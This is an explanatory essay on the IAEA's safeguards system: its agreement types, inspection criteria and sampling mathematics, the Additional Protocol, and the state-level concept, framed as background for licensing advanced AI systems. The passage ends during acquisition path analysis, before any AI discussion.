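# The IAEA State-Level Concept: Setting Nuclear Inspections by Country, and What It Implies for AI Licensing

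## Safeguards agreements and uniform inspection rules for facilities

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states keep their promises to use nuclear material and nuclear plants for peaceful purposes. These checks, called safeguards, consist of inspections, measurements, seals, cameras and extensive bookkeeping. For decades the IAEA set the amount of checking by the type of plant, so it treated similar power reactors in different countries much the same. In 2001 it began to carry out separate plans for individual countries, and since 2004 it has called the idea behind them the "state-level concept". Under this concept, the IAEA plans inspections by looking at a country's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, which may mean that two states with the same reactor are inspected at different rates.

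Some member states have objected that this leaves room for favouritism. The argument also matters for AI, because a government that wants to license the most capable systems must decide whether its conditions should depend on the site where a company trains and runs its models, on the country, or on both. The IAEA has run one inspection system based on sites and a newer one based on countries. The newer system keeps most of the older one, including the legal agreements, units of measurement and sampling mathematics.

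### The agency and the treaty

The IAEA's staff, called the Secretariat, carries out inspections under a Director General. It has about 2,500 people, including about 270 safeguards inspectors, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* (2021). Verification cost about 148 million euros in 2020, or 39 per cent of the agency's budget. The Department compares this with the New York police, who spend more than 5 billion dollars a year. Inspection days are scarce, so it matters how they are shared out.

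A Board of Governors from 35 member states oversees the Secretariat. Thirteen seats go to the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and the other 22 go to states elected by region at the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states. The Board approves safeguards agreements, considers whether states have complied with them, and can report a state to the UN Security Council. The General Conference approves the budget and can ask the Secretariat to explain how it carries out safeguards.

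Most states must accept inspection because they are parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five parties that qualify are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article III, to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In exchange, the treaty affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and commits all parties, including the five, to negotiate towards disarmament.

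### What each agreement covers

Before the IAEA can send inspectors to a state, the two must sign an agreement separate from the treaty. The type of agreement determines what the inspectors may check.

Nearly all states without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA). These agreements follow a model that the Board approved in 1971, known as INFCIRC/153. According to the IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary*, a CSA covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. The state must run a national accounting system for this material, report a starting inventory, and then keep reporting what comes in, what goes out and what remains. Inspectors check the reports against the material. The Department of Energy counted 175 such agreements in early 2020.

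India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT. They have item-specific safeguards agreements, based on a 1960s model, which cover only the items they list, such as a reactor or a shipment of fuel or heavy water. The state promises not to use those items for any military purpose. Safeguards also extend to a plant that reprocesses safeguarded spent fuel, but not to the rest of the country's nuclear programme.

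The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements. Each gives the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, and the IAEA chooses which, if any, to inspect. Since these states may lawfully have weapons, inspectors there verify only that nobody withdraws material from the chosen facilities except as the agreement allows. The agreements were made largely for commercial reasons. Countries without weapons feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries while American or British competitors were exempt, and the offers were meant to calm that fear. The IAEA also uses them to test new equipment.

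States with hardly any nuclear material can add a small quantities protocol to their CSA, which suspends most of the agreement's procedures. Under the original 1974 text, these states did not have to report their initial stock of material or let inspectors in. In 2005 the Board concluded that this was a weakness and approved a stricter text. The new text restores the initial report and the right to inspect, and it is not available to any state that has a nuclear facility or has decided to build one. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), 95 states had a small quantities protocol in operation in July of that year, 42 of them still on the old text. The IAEA was then applying safeguards in 180 states, so more than half had one.

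All this sorting happens before anyone plans an inspection. A reactor in Japan falls under safeguards automatically, while one in the United States does so only if Washington offers it and the IAEA selects it. The uniform rules that the IAEA later developed applied only to facilities under safeguards, and under the treaty, which facilities those were already depended on the country.

### The Safeguards Criteria

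The IAEA has inspected reactors and plants individually, by type of facility, since its first procedures in the 1960s. Bytchkov and Carlson's history of IAEA thinking on safeguards, *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* (2024), traces the later, more detailed rules to the annual reports on findings that the Secretariat began giving the Board in 1977. Member states wanted a way to judge the quality of the inspections behind those findings, so the Secretariat drew up performance indicators. These grew into the Safeguards Criteria, a full set of prescribed activities for each type of facility, which the IAEA developed between 1988 and 1995.

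The model CSA gives the objective of safeguards as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. Before inspectors could apply this objective, the IAEA had to define "significant", "timely" and "detection" in numbers.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of a nuclear material for which the possibility of making one explosive device cannot be ruled out. It allows for losses in processing, so it differs from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction. The amount depends on how much processing the material still needs. Plutonium and high enriched uranium (20 per cent or more uranium-235) are "direct-use" materials, which can go into a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation. Thorium and low enriched, natural and depleted uranium are "indirect-use" materials.

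To decide what counts as timely detection, the IAEA estimated how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon. It made the severe assumption that the state already has the necessary plants, has tested the processes and has the rest of the device ready. The IAEA used these conversion times to set its timeliness goals, the periods within which inspectors should be able to detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity.

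| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide and other compounds | 1 month |
| High enriched uranium, unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide and other compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
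| Low enriched, natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 t natural, 20 t depleted) | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Thorium | 20 t | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Both sets of numbers are open to dispute. The timeliness goals are close to the longest estimated conversion times, and for unirradiated plutonium and high enriched uranium they are longer. By the IAEA's own estimates, a state that removed plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have weapon parts well before the next monthly visit. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the significant quantities for plutonium and high enriched uranium have no valid technical basis and should be about one-eighth as large, which would put the plutonium threshold near 1 kg.

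The remaining number is the detection probability, which is how likely an inspection should be to reveal that a significant quantity is missing. The Criteria set it at high (90 per cent), medium (50 per cent) or low (20 per cent), depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the usual levels as 90 per cent for direct-use material, 50 per cent for indirect-use material and 20 per cent for checking indirect-use material that is already under seal.

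Using these values, the IAEA worked out for each type of facility how an operator might remove a significant quantity and hide the loss. The operator might replace real fuel with dummy assemblies, falsify shipping records, or borrow material from another site during an inspection. The Criteria then listed the countermeasures. At least once a year, the operator had to take a physical inventory and inspectors had to verify it. Inspectors also audited the books, checked transfers in and out, confirmed the design of the plant, tested the operator's measuring equipment, applied seals, and installed cameras. The yearly inventory was meant to detect gradual theft that might be hidden by measurement error, while visits between inventories were meant to detect the sudden removal of a large amount.

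The conversion times make sense only for a state that can convert the material, and many states have no known plant for separating plutonium or enriching uranium. The IAEA decided that it could not rule out such a capability in any state, "regardless of State-specific factors", in the words of its *Glossary*. The uniform inspection rules depend on this assumption.

### How many items, how often

Suppose a store holds 200 sealed containers, each with 4 kg of plutonium. A significant quantity is 8 kg, so a diverter would have to replace two containers with dummies to obtain one. How many containers must an inspector open or measure to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy?

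The IAEA's formula is

n = N × (1 − b^(1/d)), rounded up to the next whole number,

where n is the number of items to check, N the number of items in the group, b the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and d the number of items that together make up a significant quantity. The reasoning behind it is short. If the inspector checks a fraction n/N of the items at random, any one dummy escapes with a probability of 1 − n/N. All d of them escape with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times. Set that equal to b, solve for n, and the formula follows.

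For the plutonium store, N is 200, d is 2 and b is 0.1. The square root of 0.1 is about 0.316, so the inspector must check 200 × (1 − 0.316), which rounds up to 137 containers, more than two thirds of the store.

The same calculation applies if the plutonium is replaced by 200 cylinders of low enriched uranium, each containing 40 kg of uranium-235. A significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, so two cylinders are again enough to supply it, and N and d are unchanged. Because this is indirect-use material, the required detection probability drops to 50 per cent, and the inspector checks 59 cylinders. If the cylinders are already under IAEA seal and a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough, the inspector checks 22.

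Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, describe the formula as an approximation because the chance of picking a dummy changes slightly with each item the inspector sets aside. In this example, the exact calculation gives the same sample sizes, including the 59 and the 22. It puts the chance of detection at 90.2 per cent with 137 containers and 89.9 per cent with 136.

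The number of checks depends heavily on the size of the items and on the significant quantity. If the 200 containers held 1 kg of plutonium each, a diverter would have to tamper with eight, and 51 checks would give the same 90 per cent chance of detection. If the significant quantity were cut to 1 kg, as the Natural Resources Defense Council's argument implies, a single 4 kg container in the original store would be more than enough for a weapon. Then d would be 1, and the inspector would have to check 180 of the 200.

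Geist works through a more ordinary case, a power station with 100 assemblies of low enriched fuel, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. A thief would need 15 assemblies to obtain a significant quantity. Inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of detecting that theft if they count all 100 assemblies and measure five at random. Each measurement only has to show that the assembly contains nuclear material, because a thief would have to take whole assemblies. At a plant that handles powder or pellets, a thief could instead take a little from every batch, so inspectors have to combine quick tests with precise ones. For 200 items of 5 kg at such a plant, Geist's sampling plan has six checks for items that are empty or nearly so, three for items with a sizeable part missing, and one laboratory analysis for small shortfalls.

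These percentages are the odds that an inspector picks a falsified item. The real chance of detection can be lower because instruments sometimes fail to detect the falsification.

The sample size determines how intensive an inspection is, and the timeliness goals determine how often inspections happen. The plutonium store needs a check every month, one of which can coincide with the yearly inventory, while the uranium store needs one check a year. The required probability depends on the purpose of the visit, and seals and cameras can do much of the checking between inventories, so the yearly workload for the plutonium store is not simply 137 items times twelve. The two stores still need very different amounts of inspection, and the difference comes entirely from what is in the containers, since the calculation does not take the country into account.

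The model CSA also limits routine inspections at each facility, measured in person-days of one inspector on site for up to eight hours. A reactor or a sealed store may get at most 50 a year. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the limit is 30 times the square root of the amount of material, but never less than 450. The amount is measured in weighted kilograms, which for plutonium are the same as ordinary kilograms. A plant with 800 kg of plutonium could receive up to about 850 person-days, and four times as much plutonium would only double that limit. Other facilities have a limit of 100 person-days plus 0.4 for each weighted kilogram, and the smallest get one routine inspection a year. The IAEA often needs far fewer person-days than it is allowed. These limits, too, depend only on the plant and its material.

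### What uniformity gave, and what it cost

Under uniform rules, a government could work out in advance roughly what inspections a new plant would bring, and could see that a neighbour with the same plant would get the same. IAEA officials did not have to say which governments they trusted. This mattered a lot to the IAEA because its Board includes rivals and it depends on the consent of the states it inspects. Russia later described this older system as the objective one.

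The rules also made the IAEA's own performance visible, because the Secretariat could report for each facility whether the agency had met the inspection goal and, if not, why. This exposed gaps that a looser standard might have let pass for years. Bytchkov and Carlson give examples from the 1980s. Inspectors had no adequate way to verify spent fuel in cooling ponds, so the agency introduced a night-vision device that detects the fuel's faint glow under water. They also could not properly measure finished fuel assemblies at the factory until a new neutron detector was introduced.

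The drawback was that the rules concentrated inspections in states with many facilities. Spent fuel contains plutonium and has a timeliness goal of three months, so a power reactor with fuel in its pond needs about four inspections a year. On that rule alone, a state with forty such reactors gets 160 inspections and a state with one gets four. As a result, before the reforms of the 1990s, a large part of the inspection work went to Japan, West Germany and Canada, which had big civil nuclear industries, had no nuclear weapons and cooperated with the inspectors. The United States also had a big industry, but under its voluntary offer the IAEA did not have to inspect most of it. The IAEA had little inspection time to distribute. In 1993 it spent about 8,500 person-days on inspections worldwide, and the hypothetical plant with 800 kg of plutonium would have used a tenth of that if inspected up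 to its legal ceiling.

This pattern is partly justified, because a state with tonnes of plutonium has more to divert than a state with a research reactor, and inspectors ought to go where the material is. That reasoning is stronger for plutonium and high enriched uranium than for the low enriched and natural uranium that makes up much of an ordinary power programme. Low enriched and natural uranium are dangerous only if the state can secretly enrich them, or irradiate them and separate the plutonium. The Criteria were based on the assumption that every country had a hidden plant for doing this, but they gave inspectors no way to find out whether one existed.

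The law did not require such strict uniformity. The model CSA requires the IAEA to consider how well the state's own accounting system works, how independent that system is of the plant's operator, the rest of the country's fuel cycle, and how far the country depends on others when setting the routine inspection effort for a facility. All of these can differ between two states with identical reactors. The ceilings were fixed, but the agency had discretion below them from the beginning, and it chose to exercise that discretion through the Criteria.

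The same focus on listed facilities limited what the IAEA could conclude. It could counter some tricks that involved more than one site, for example by inspecting sister plants at the same time to catch an operator borrowing material from one for the other. But inspectors verified what a state had declared, at the locations it had declared. Bytchkov and Carlson point out that the facility-level approach did not include checking whether the declaration was complete, although a CSA covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, declared or not. In its report for 1990, the Secretariat judged it reasonable to conclude that the material under safeguards had remained in peaceful use. That conclusion did not cover undeclared material, and within a year inspectors were uncovering a hidden weapons programme in Iraq, a state with a CSA.

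## The Additional Protocol and the conclusion about a state as a whole

Iraq accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1972. By the 1980s inspectors were visiting its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and the enriched fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied, and found that Iraq's records matched the material. Meanwhile, scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings on the same site, which Iraq had not declared and inspectors had no routine right to enter.

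The programme was discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up all nuclear weapons work and gave the IAEA the power to go anywhere and to remove or destroy what it found. Inspectors followed leads from defectors and foreign intelligence services. In June, Iraqi guards fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks driving away with large equipment. In July, Iraq admitted that it had been enriching uranium with electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and later abandoned. Iraq had one large plant at Tarmiya, was building a second, and was also developing centrifuges.

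Iraq had also misused sites under inspection. It had secretly irradiated uranium in a safeguarded reactor and separated a few grams of plutonium. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash program to extract the highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded fuel and make a weapon before inspectors could raise the alarm. Bombing ended the program, and the IAEA learned of the program only in 1995.

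More frequent visits to the reactors might have exposed the crash plan, but inspectors still would not have found Tarmiya, because they went only to places Iraq had declared.

### Reinterpreting the existing agreements

The IAEA's Board could address part of this problem under existing law. A CSA covers all peaceful nuclear material, declared or not, so the IAEA could argue that it had always been entitled to look for material a state had not declared. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the agency could go beyond routine inspections and carry out special inspections to make sure that all such material was under safeguards. It also asked states to submit the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Previously, a state could wait until 180 days before the plant received nuclear material, when the plant might be almost finished. In 1993 the Board endorsed a voluntary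 scheme for reporting trade in nuclear material and certain equipment.

Two other cases pushed the Board in the same direction. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 with a large stock of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors had to reconstruct years of production to judge whether it had declared everything, but they had wide access and could consult operating records. The IAEA's dispute with North Korea in 1992 and 1993, by contrast, showed how little the agency could do when a government refused access.

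In March 1995 the Board endorsed the principle that safeguards should verify that declarations are both correct and complete. A declaration is correct if the listed material is there, and complete if there is nothing else to list. The IAEA's 1990 conclusion had addressed only correctness.

In 1993, the Secretariat began Programme 93+2, a review of how to detect undeclared activities. It was named for its start year and its two-year schedule, which was intended to produce results before the 1995 NPT conference. The Secretariat divided its proposals into measures the IAEA could take under existing agreements and measures that needed new legal authority. The second group became the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540). A committee open to all member states negotiated the text, and the Board approved it in May 1997.

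### What a comprehensive agreement allows by itself

Where a state has only a CSA, the IAEA can still look for signs of undeclared work. Its staff can study satellite images and published sources, check the design of declared plants, and take samples to test for traces of nuclear material where inspectors already have access. In 2025 the IAEA bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

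Following up a suspicion on the ground is harder. Routine inspections are limited to agreed points within declared facilities. A special inspection can go further, but the state has to agree to the access. If it refuses, the Board can declare the inspection essential and urgent. If the state still refuses, the IAEA can only report it to the Security Council. The agency has hardly ever used special inspections.

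Inspectors do not always get full access, even to declared plants. In the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), the Secretariat told the Board that three states had kept inspectors out of certain areas of declared facilities. The inspectors wanted to verify the national authorities' indication that these areas held no nuclear material.

Syria shows how narrow the resulting conclusion can be. It has a CSA and, at the end of 2023, had no protocol. The IAEA considers it very likely that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour in 2007 was a reactor that Syria should have declared. Yet the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) concluded that Syria's declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. These findings are compatible because the annual conclusion for a state with only a CSA does not cover undeclared material. The IAEA explains that without the protocol's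 measures it cannot give credible assurance that the state as a whole has no such material.

### What states declare under the protocol

The Additional Protocol (AP) adds to a state's safeguards agreement and cannot exist without one. Rockwood (2018) points out in *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* that a state with a CSA must accept all of the AP's measures or none. The five nuclear-weapon states may choose which measures to accept.

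Under a CSA, a state mainly reports nuclear material and the plants that handle it. The protocol extends reporting to the work that would come before a secret plant, and to the industry needed to supply one. The state must describe:

- research and development related to the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material;
- every building on a nuclear site, with its use and contents where the use does not make these clear;
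- factories that make items such as centrifuge rotor tubes, or that build hot cells for handling highly radioactive material;
- uranium mines, plants that concentrate ore, and larger stocks of uranium concentrate;
- exports of specialised nuclear equipment, and imports if the IAEA asks about them;
- plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force. Updates follow each year, with quarterly reports on equipment exports.

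These declarations can reveal activities that inspections missed. South Korea's protocol entered into force in February 2004. That August, as it prepared its first declaration, the government disclosed that scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000 without telling the IAEA. This was far below a significant quantity, but the old system had not been designed to find this kind of work.

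A state's declaration is useful to the IAEA even though the state would leave out a secret weapons programme, because the agency has many more statements to compare with imports, scientific papers and satellite images. A government that conceals an enrichment plant may also have to conceal the factory that makes its parts and the mine that feeds it.

### Where inspectors may go, and what they may take

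Inspectors can check these declarations through "complementary access", the protocol's term for visits that go beyond ordinary inspections. The model protocol sets different grounds for these visits depending on the type of place.

| Place | Permitted reason for the visit |
|---|---|
| Anywhere on the site of a declared facility | To make sure that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity |
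| Uranium mines, concentration plants and other declared places with nuclear material outside the routine procedures | The same |
| A facility that the state has declared decommissioned | To confirm that it is |
| Declared research centres and equipment factories without nuclear material | To settle a question about whether declarations are correct and complete, or to resolve an inconsistency |
| Any other location the IAEA names | The same, but only to take environmental samples there |

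The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice for access and state its reasons. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site for an inspection or to check the plant's design, they need give only two hours' notice to see any other place on that site, or less in exceptional cases. At Tuwaitha, this rule would have let inspectors ask to see the undeclared buildings the same day.

States negotiated limits in return. The IAEA may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it cannot routinely inspect every factory on the list. When it has a question or sees an inconsistency, it must normally give the state a chance to explain before asking for access. A government can also arrange "managed access", for instance by covering equipment, to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons. A government that cannot provide access to a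 factory or an undeclared location must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in some other way.

A day's notice gives a state time to move equipment, but removing every trace is much harder. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories check the cloths for microscopic particles. The mix of isotopes in a single particle can show whether the uranium has been enriched. The IAEA has taken such samples at declared enrichment plants and hot cells since the mid-1990s, under its existing authority. The protocol also lets it take them at places the state has never declared.

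Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016 until February 2021. During that period inspectors used complementary access at undeclared locations, and the IAEA found particles of processed uranium at three of them. In 2023 Iran provided information about the particles at one of the three. The IAEA then stopped treating that matter as outstanding, but did not change its assessment that undeclared nuclear-related work had taken place there. The samples gave the IAEA evidence to confront Iran with, but it still needed Iran's cooperation to establish what had happened to the material.

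### Drawing the broader conclusion, and losing it

The IAEA evaluates every state with a safeguards agreement each year. For a state with both a CSA and a protocol, staff compare what the state has declared, what inspectors have found, and what the agency knows from other sources. Staff must complete this evaluation, carry out any necessary complementary access, and address every anomaly, discrepancy and inconsistency. If no concerns remain, the agency draws the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities.

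In 2019 the conclusion depended on two findings: no sign that the state had diverted declared material, and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. By 2023 the IAEA had separately listed a third finding, no sign of undeclared production or processing at declared facilities. Iraq had done such undeclared work when it irradiated uranium in a safeguarded reactor.

All of these are findings that the IAEA saw no indication of something. Their reliability depends on how hard the agency looked and how much the state let it see, so it will not draw the broader conclusion without an Additional Protocol. Even with one, the conclusion is a judgement based on the available evidence and cannot prove that no secret plant exists.

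The IAEA has to draw the conclusion again every year. According to *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026), the United Arab Emirates, whose protocol entered into force in December 2010, received it for the fourth consecutive year in the report for 2025. The country had therefore waited about twelve years for its first conclusion.

In the summary of its report for 2019, the IAEA told the Board that it could no longer draw the conclusion for one state, Libya. Libya had declared nuclear material at a certain location under its protocol, and the agency still could not verify what had become of it. This had weakened the agency's ability to apply safeguards to the material, though it reported no sign of diversion. The agency drew the narrower conclusion that Libya's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, and it continued to apply integrated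 safeguards there in part.

In the same year, inspectors missed a planned check at a research reactor in Sevastopol, in Crimea, the part of Ukraine that Russia had occupied since 2014. Ukraine kept its broader conclusion because the IAEA judged its other information sufficient. By 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine had lost it. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), the agency still could not draw the conclusion for 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying certain declared material. A government can therefore lose the conclusion without doing anything wrong. This is consistent for an agency that reports what it can verify, but it makes the list of states with the conclusion a poor guide to which governments are trustworthy.

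A missing broader conclusion also does not always mean that the IAEA suspects the state. In 2019, 23 states with an Additional Protocol submitted no declarations under it, and 16 of these had never submitted any. Nearly all had small quantities protocols, and many probably had too few officials to do the paperwork. Other states have been under evaluation for a long time. Azerbaijan's Additional Protocol entered into force in November 2000, and 23 years later the IAEA had not finished the work needed for a broader conclusion.

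### Fewer routine inspections

Once the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion and made the necessary arrangements with the state, it can introduce integrated safeguards, under a framework the Board approved in 2002. Integrated safeguards combine measures under the CSA and the protocol, so the IAEA can do less routine work at declared plants when it is more confident that the state has no undeclared activities.

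For example, the Criteria called for four inspections a year at a power reactor that uses low enriched uranium, on the assumption that the state might already have a secret reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium in the spent fuel. If the IAEA has good grounds to believe that there is no such plant, it can conclude that the state would have to build one first and would need much longer to make a weapon from stolen spent fuel. The agency can then extend the timeliness goal from three months to a year. Inspectors still verify the annual inventory, but fewer visits, made at random and at short notice, replace the other three inspections.

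The state with forty reactors from the earlier example received 160 inspections a year. Suppose that under integrated safeguards every reactor has its annual inventory check and the IAEA selects one in five for a random visit. That makes 48 inspections, a cut of 70 per cent. But someone who removes fuel from a reactor just after its inventory check now has at most a one-in-five chance of facing an extra visit before the next check, so the loss may go unnoticed for most of a year. This is acceptable only if the IAEA is right that the state has no reprocessing plant. A store of separated plutonium would not qualify for the same reduction, because that material does not need reprocessing.

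Rockwood surveyed 20 states with Additional Protocols, from large nuclear industries to countries with almost no nuclear activity, along with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear authority. Nearly all reported fewer IAEA missions, although the size of the drop varied with their nuclear activities. They also had to change laws, train operators and find extra staff, especially in the early years, but thought the benefits outweighed the extra work. These governments had already chosen the protocol, so they may have been more inclined to judge it favourably.

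The IAEA has become more careful about promising reductions. In its report for 2019, it wrote that the intensity of inspections under integrated safeguards "can be reduced". In its 2023 statement, it wrote instead that their frequency and intensity "are optimized". Where integrated safeguards do not apply, inspectors work either from a plan for the individual state or from the old Criteria.

### How many states have reached each stage

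For 2024 the IAEA reported on 190 states with safeguards agreements in force, not counting North Korea, where it could not work.

| Safeguards in force, 2024 | States | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| CSA and protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| CSA and protocol | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| CSA without protocol | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
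| CSA with the old small quantities text | 15 | No conclusion |
| Item-specific agreement | 3 | Safeguarded items remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer agreement | 5 | Material at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows |

The 15 states without a conclusion lack one because the IAEA stopped drawing conclusions for states that keep the 1974 text. One of the 15 has an Additional Protocol. Of the 75 states in the top category, 71 were under integrated safeguards, according to Japan's atomic research agency, JAEA.

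At the Board's June 2026 meeting, the European Union reported that 75 states had the broader conclusion and that another 63 with a CSA and a protocol were still being evaluated. In 2019 the numbers were 69 and 62. Between 2019 and 2023, six states joined the first group and Ukraine left it, and Morocco joined in 2024. The second group has not shrunk in six years because new states have joined it about as fast as others have left.

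The protocol has spread more quickly. It was in force in 66 states in May 2005, 101 in June 2010 and 144 in June 2025, and 138 of those 144 states also had a CSA. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reported that 47 states had a safeguards agreement but no protocol. In 2026 Guinea and Somalia brought both a CSA and a protocol into force, which left Equatorial Guinea as the only NPT party without a CSA.

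### Should the protocol stay voluntary?

Most of the states without an Additional Protocol have little to inspect. At the end of 2019, 46 states had a CSA but no Additional Protocol in force, and 34 of them had a small quantities protocol. The political argument is mainly about states like the other 12. These included Algeria, Belarus, Iran, Malaysia and Tunisia, which had signed an Additional Protocol but not brought it into force, and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Syria and Venezuela, which had not signed one.

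Forty-seven states and the European Union argue for universal adoption of the Additional Protocol in the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Strengthening the International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards* (2025), a working paper whose sponsors include Iraq. The sponsors argue that the IAEA must verify both declared material and the absence of undeclared material to fully achieve the aims of Article III of the NPT, and that it needs the protocol to do so. They therefore call a CSA with a protocol "the current verification standard". They add that exporters need the assurance this verification provides before they sell nuclear technology, and that the same assurance lets the IAEA distribute its resources better. In June 2026 the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026) again urged every remaining state to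 bring a protocol into force.

Brazil argues that it has already done its part. Its constitution restricts nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, and since the early 1990s Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other through a joint agency, ABACC, which is also a party to their safeguards agreement with the IAEA. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil ruled out further obligations under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Brazil also has technology to protect, since it is developing a nuclear-powered submarine and enriches uranium at Resende with centrifuges of its own design, which it insisted on partly hiding from IAEA inspectors in 2004.

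Egypt objects mainly because Israel remains outside the NPT. It sees no reason to accept closer inspection while its neighbour's main nuclear facilities go uninspected, and it has long demanded a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. Many non-aligned states argue more generally that the protocol was negotiated as a voluntary measure, and that others should not turn it into a duty by calling it a standard.

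The holdouts are right about the law. The NPT parties agreed in 2010 that each state decides for itself whether to conclude a protocol, which becomes binding once it is in force. The sponsors' argument from Article III explains why the IAEA needs the protocol, but it does not establish a legal obligation to conclude one. Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna maintains that Iran is an exception because reinstated Security Council resolutions require it to apply its protocol. Iran denies that those resolutions are back in force.

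The holdouts' position is weaker on verification. Israel's exemption and slow disarmament are real grievances, but they have no bearing on whether Egypt or Brazil has undeclared material. ABACC's inspectors provide additional evidence about Brazil, but they too concentrate on nuclear material and the plants that handle it, and their work does not give the IAEA the access to research centres and equipment factories that the protocol would. Managed access could also meet some of Brazil's concerns about its centrifuges.

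Supplier countries have meanwhile restricted nuclear exports to states that refuse the protocol. Australia will sell uranium to a state without nuclear weapons only if that state has a protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, made the protocol a condition for transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology, but allowed a regional arrangement like ABACC to take its place temporarily. Brazil and Argentina can therefore remain eligible for those transfers without a protocol, but not for the broader conclusion or the lighter inspection schedule that comes with it.

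## How the IAEA maps a state's possible routes to weapons material

Under integrated safeguards, the IAEA visits power reactors less often because it believes the state has no secret reprocessing plant. Acquisition path analysis applies the same reasoning to every plausible way a state with a CSA could obtain weapons material. IAEA staff work out what the state would have to do at each stage, how long that would take, and where inspectors or analysts could notice it.

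The idea predates state-level planning, since the Secretariat based the Safeguards Criteria on a similar study of each type of plant. But the Criteria listed safeguards activities without their purposes. The IAEA told its Board in 2014 that, as a result, it had focused on completing the listed activities and less on what they were meant to detect. In a state-level approach, staff set the purposes before they choose the activities.

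### From a general aim to a particular inspection

The IAEA has the same three generic objectives in every state with a CSA, whether or not the state has an Additional Protocol. It tries to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state.

These aims are too broad for planning individual inspections. The IAEA therefore has an evaluation group for each state, made up of specialists from its safeguards department, which lists the technically plausible paths. A path is a chain of steps that ends with material ready for use in a weapon. The analysis does not cover the design or assembly of the weapon itself. For every step, the group sets a technical objective, which specifies what the IAEA should be able to detect.

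The IAEA gives the example of a state with two declared facilities, a research reactor and a conversion plant, which changes uranium from one chemical form to another. The state could take uranium from the plant, make it into pieces called targets, and place them in a reactor, where neutrons would turn some of the uranium into plutonium. It could then separate the plutonium chemically.

| Step | Where it happens | What the IAEA tries to detect | Generic objective it serves |
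|---|---|---|---|
| Take uranium from the conversion plant | Declared plant | Missing uranium | Diversion of declared material |
| Make the uranium into targets | Undeclared workshop | Secret manufacture of targets | Undeclared activities in the state |
| Irradiate the targets | Declared reactor | Misuse of the reactor | Undeclared production at a declared facility |
| Separate the plutonium | Undeclared plant | Secret reprocessing | Undeclared activities in the state |

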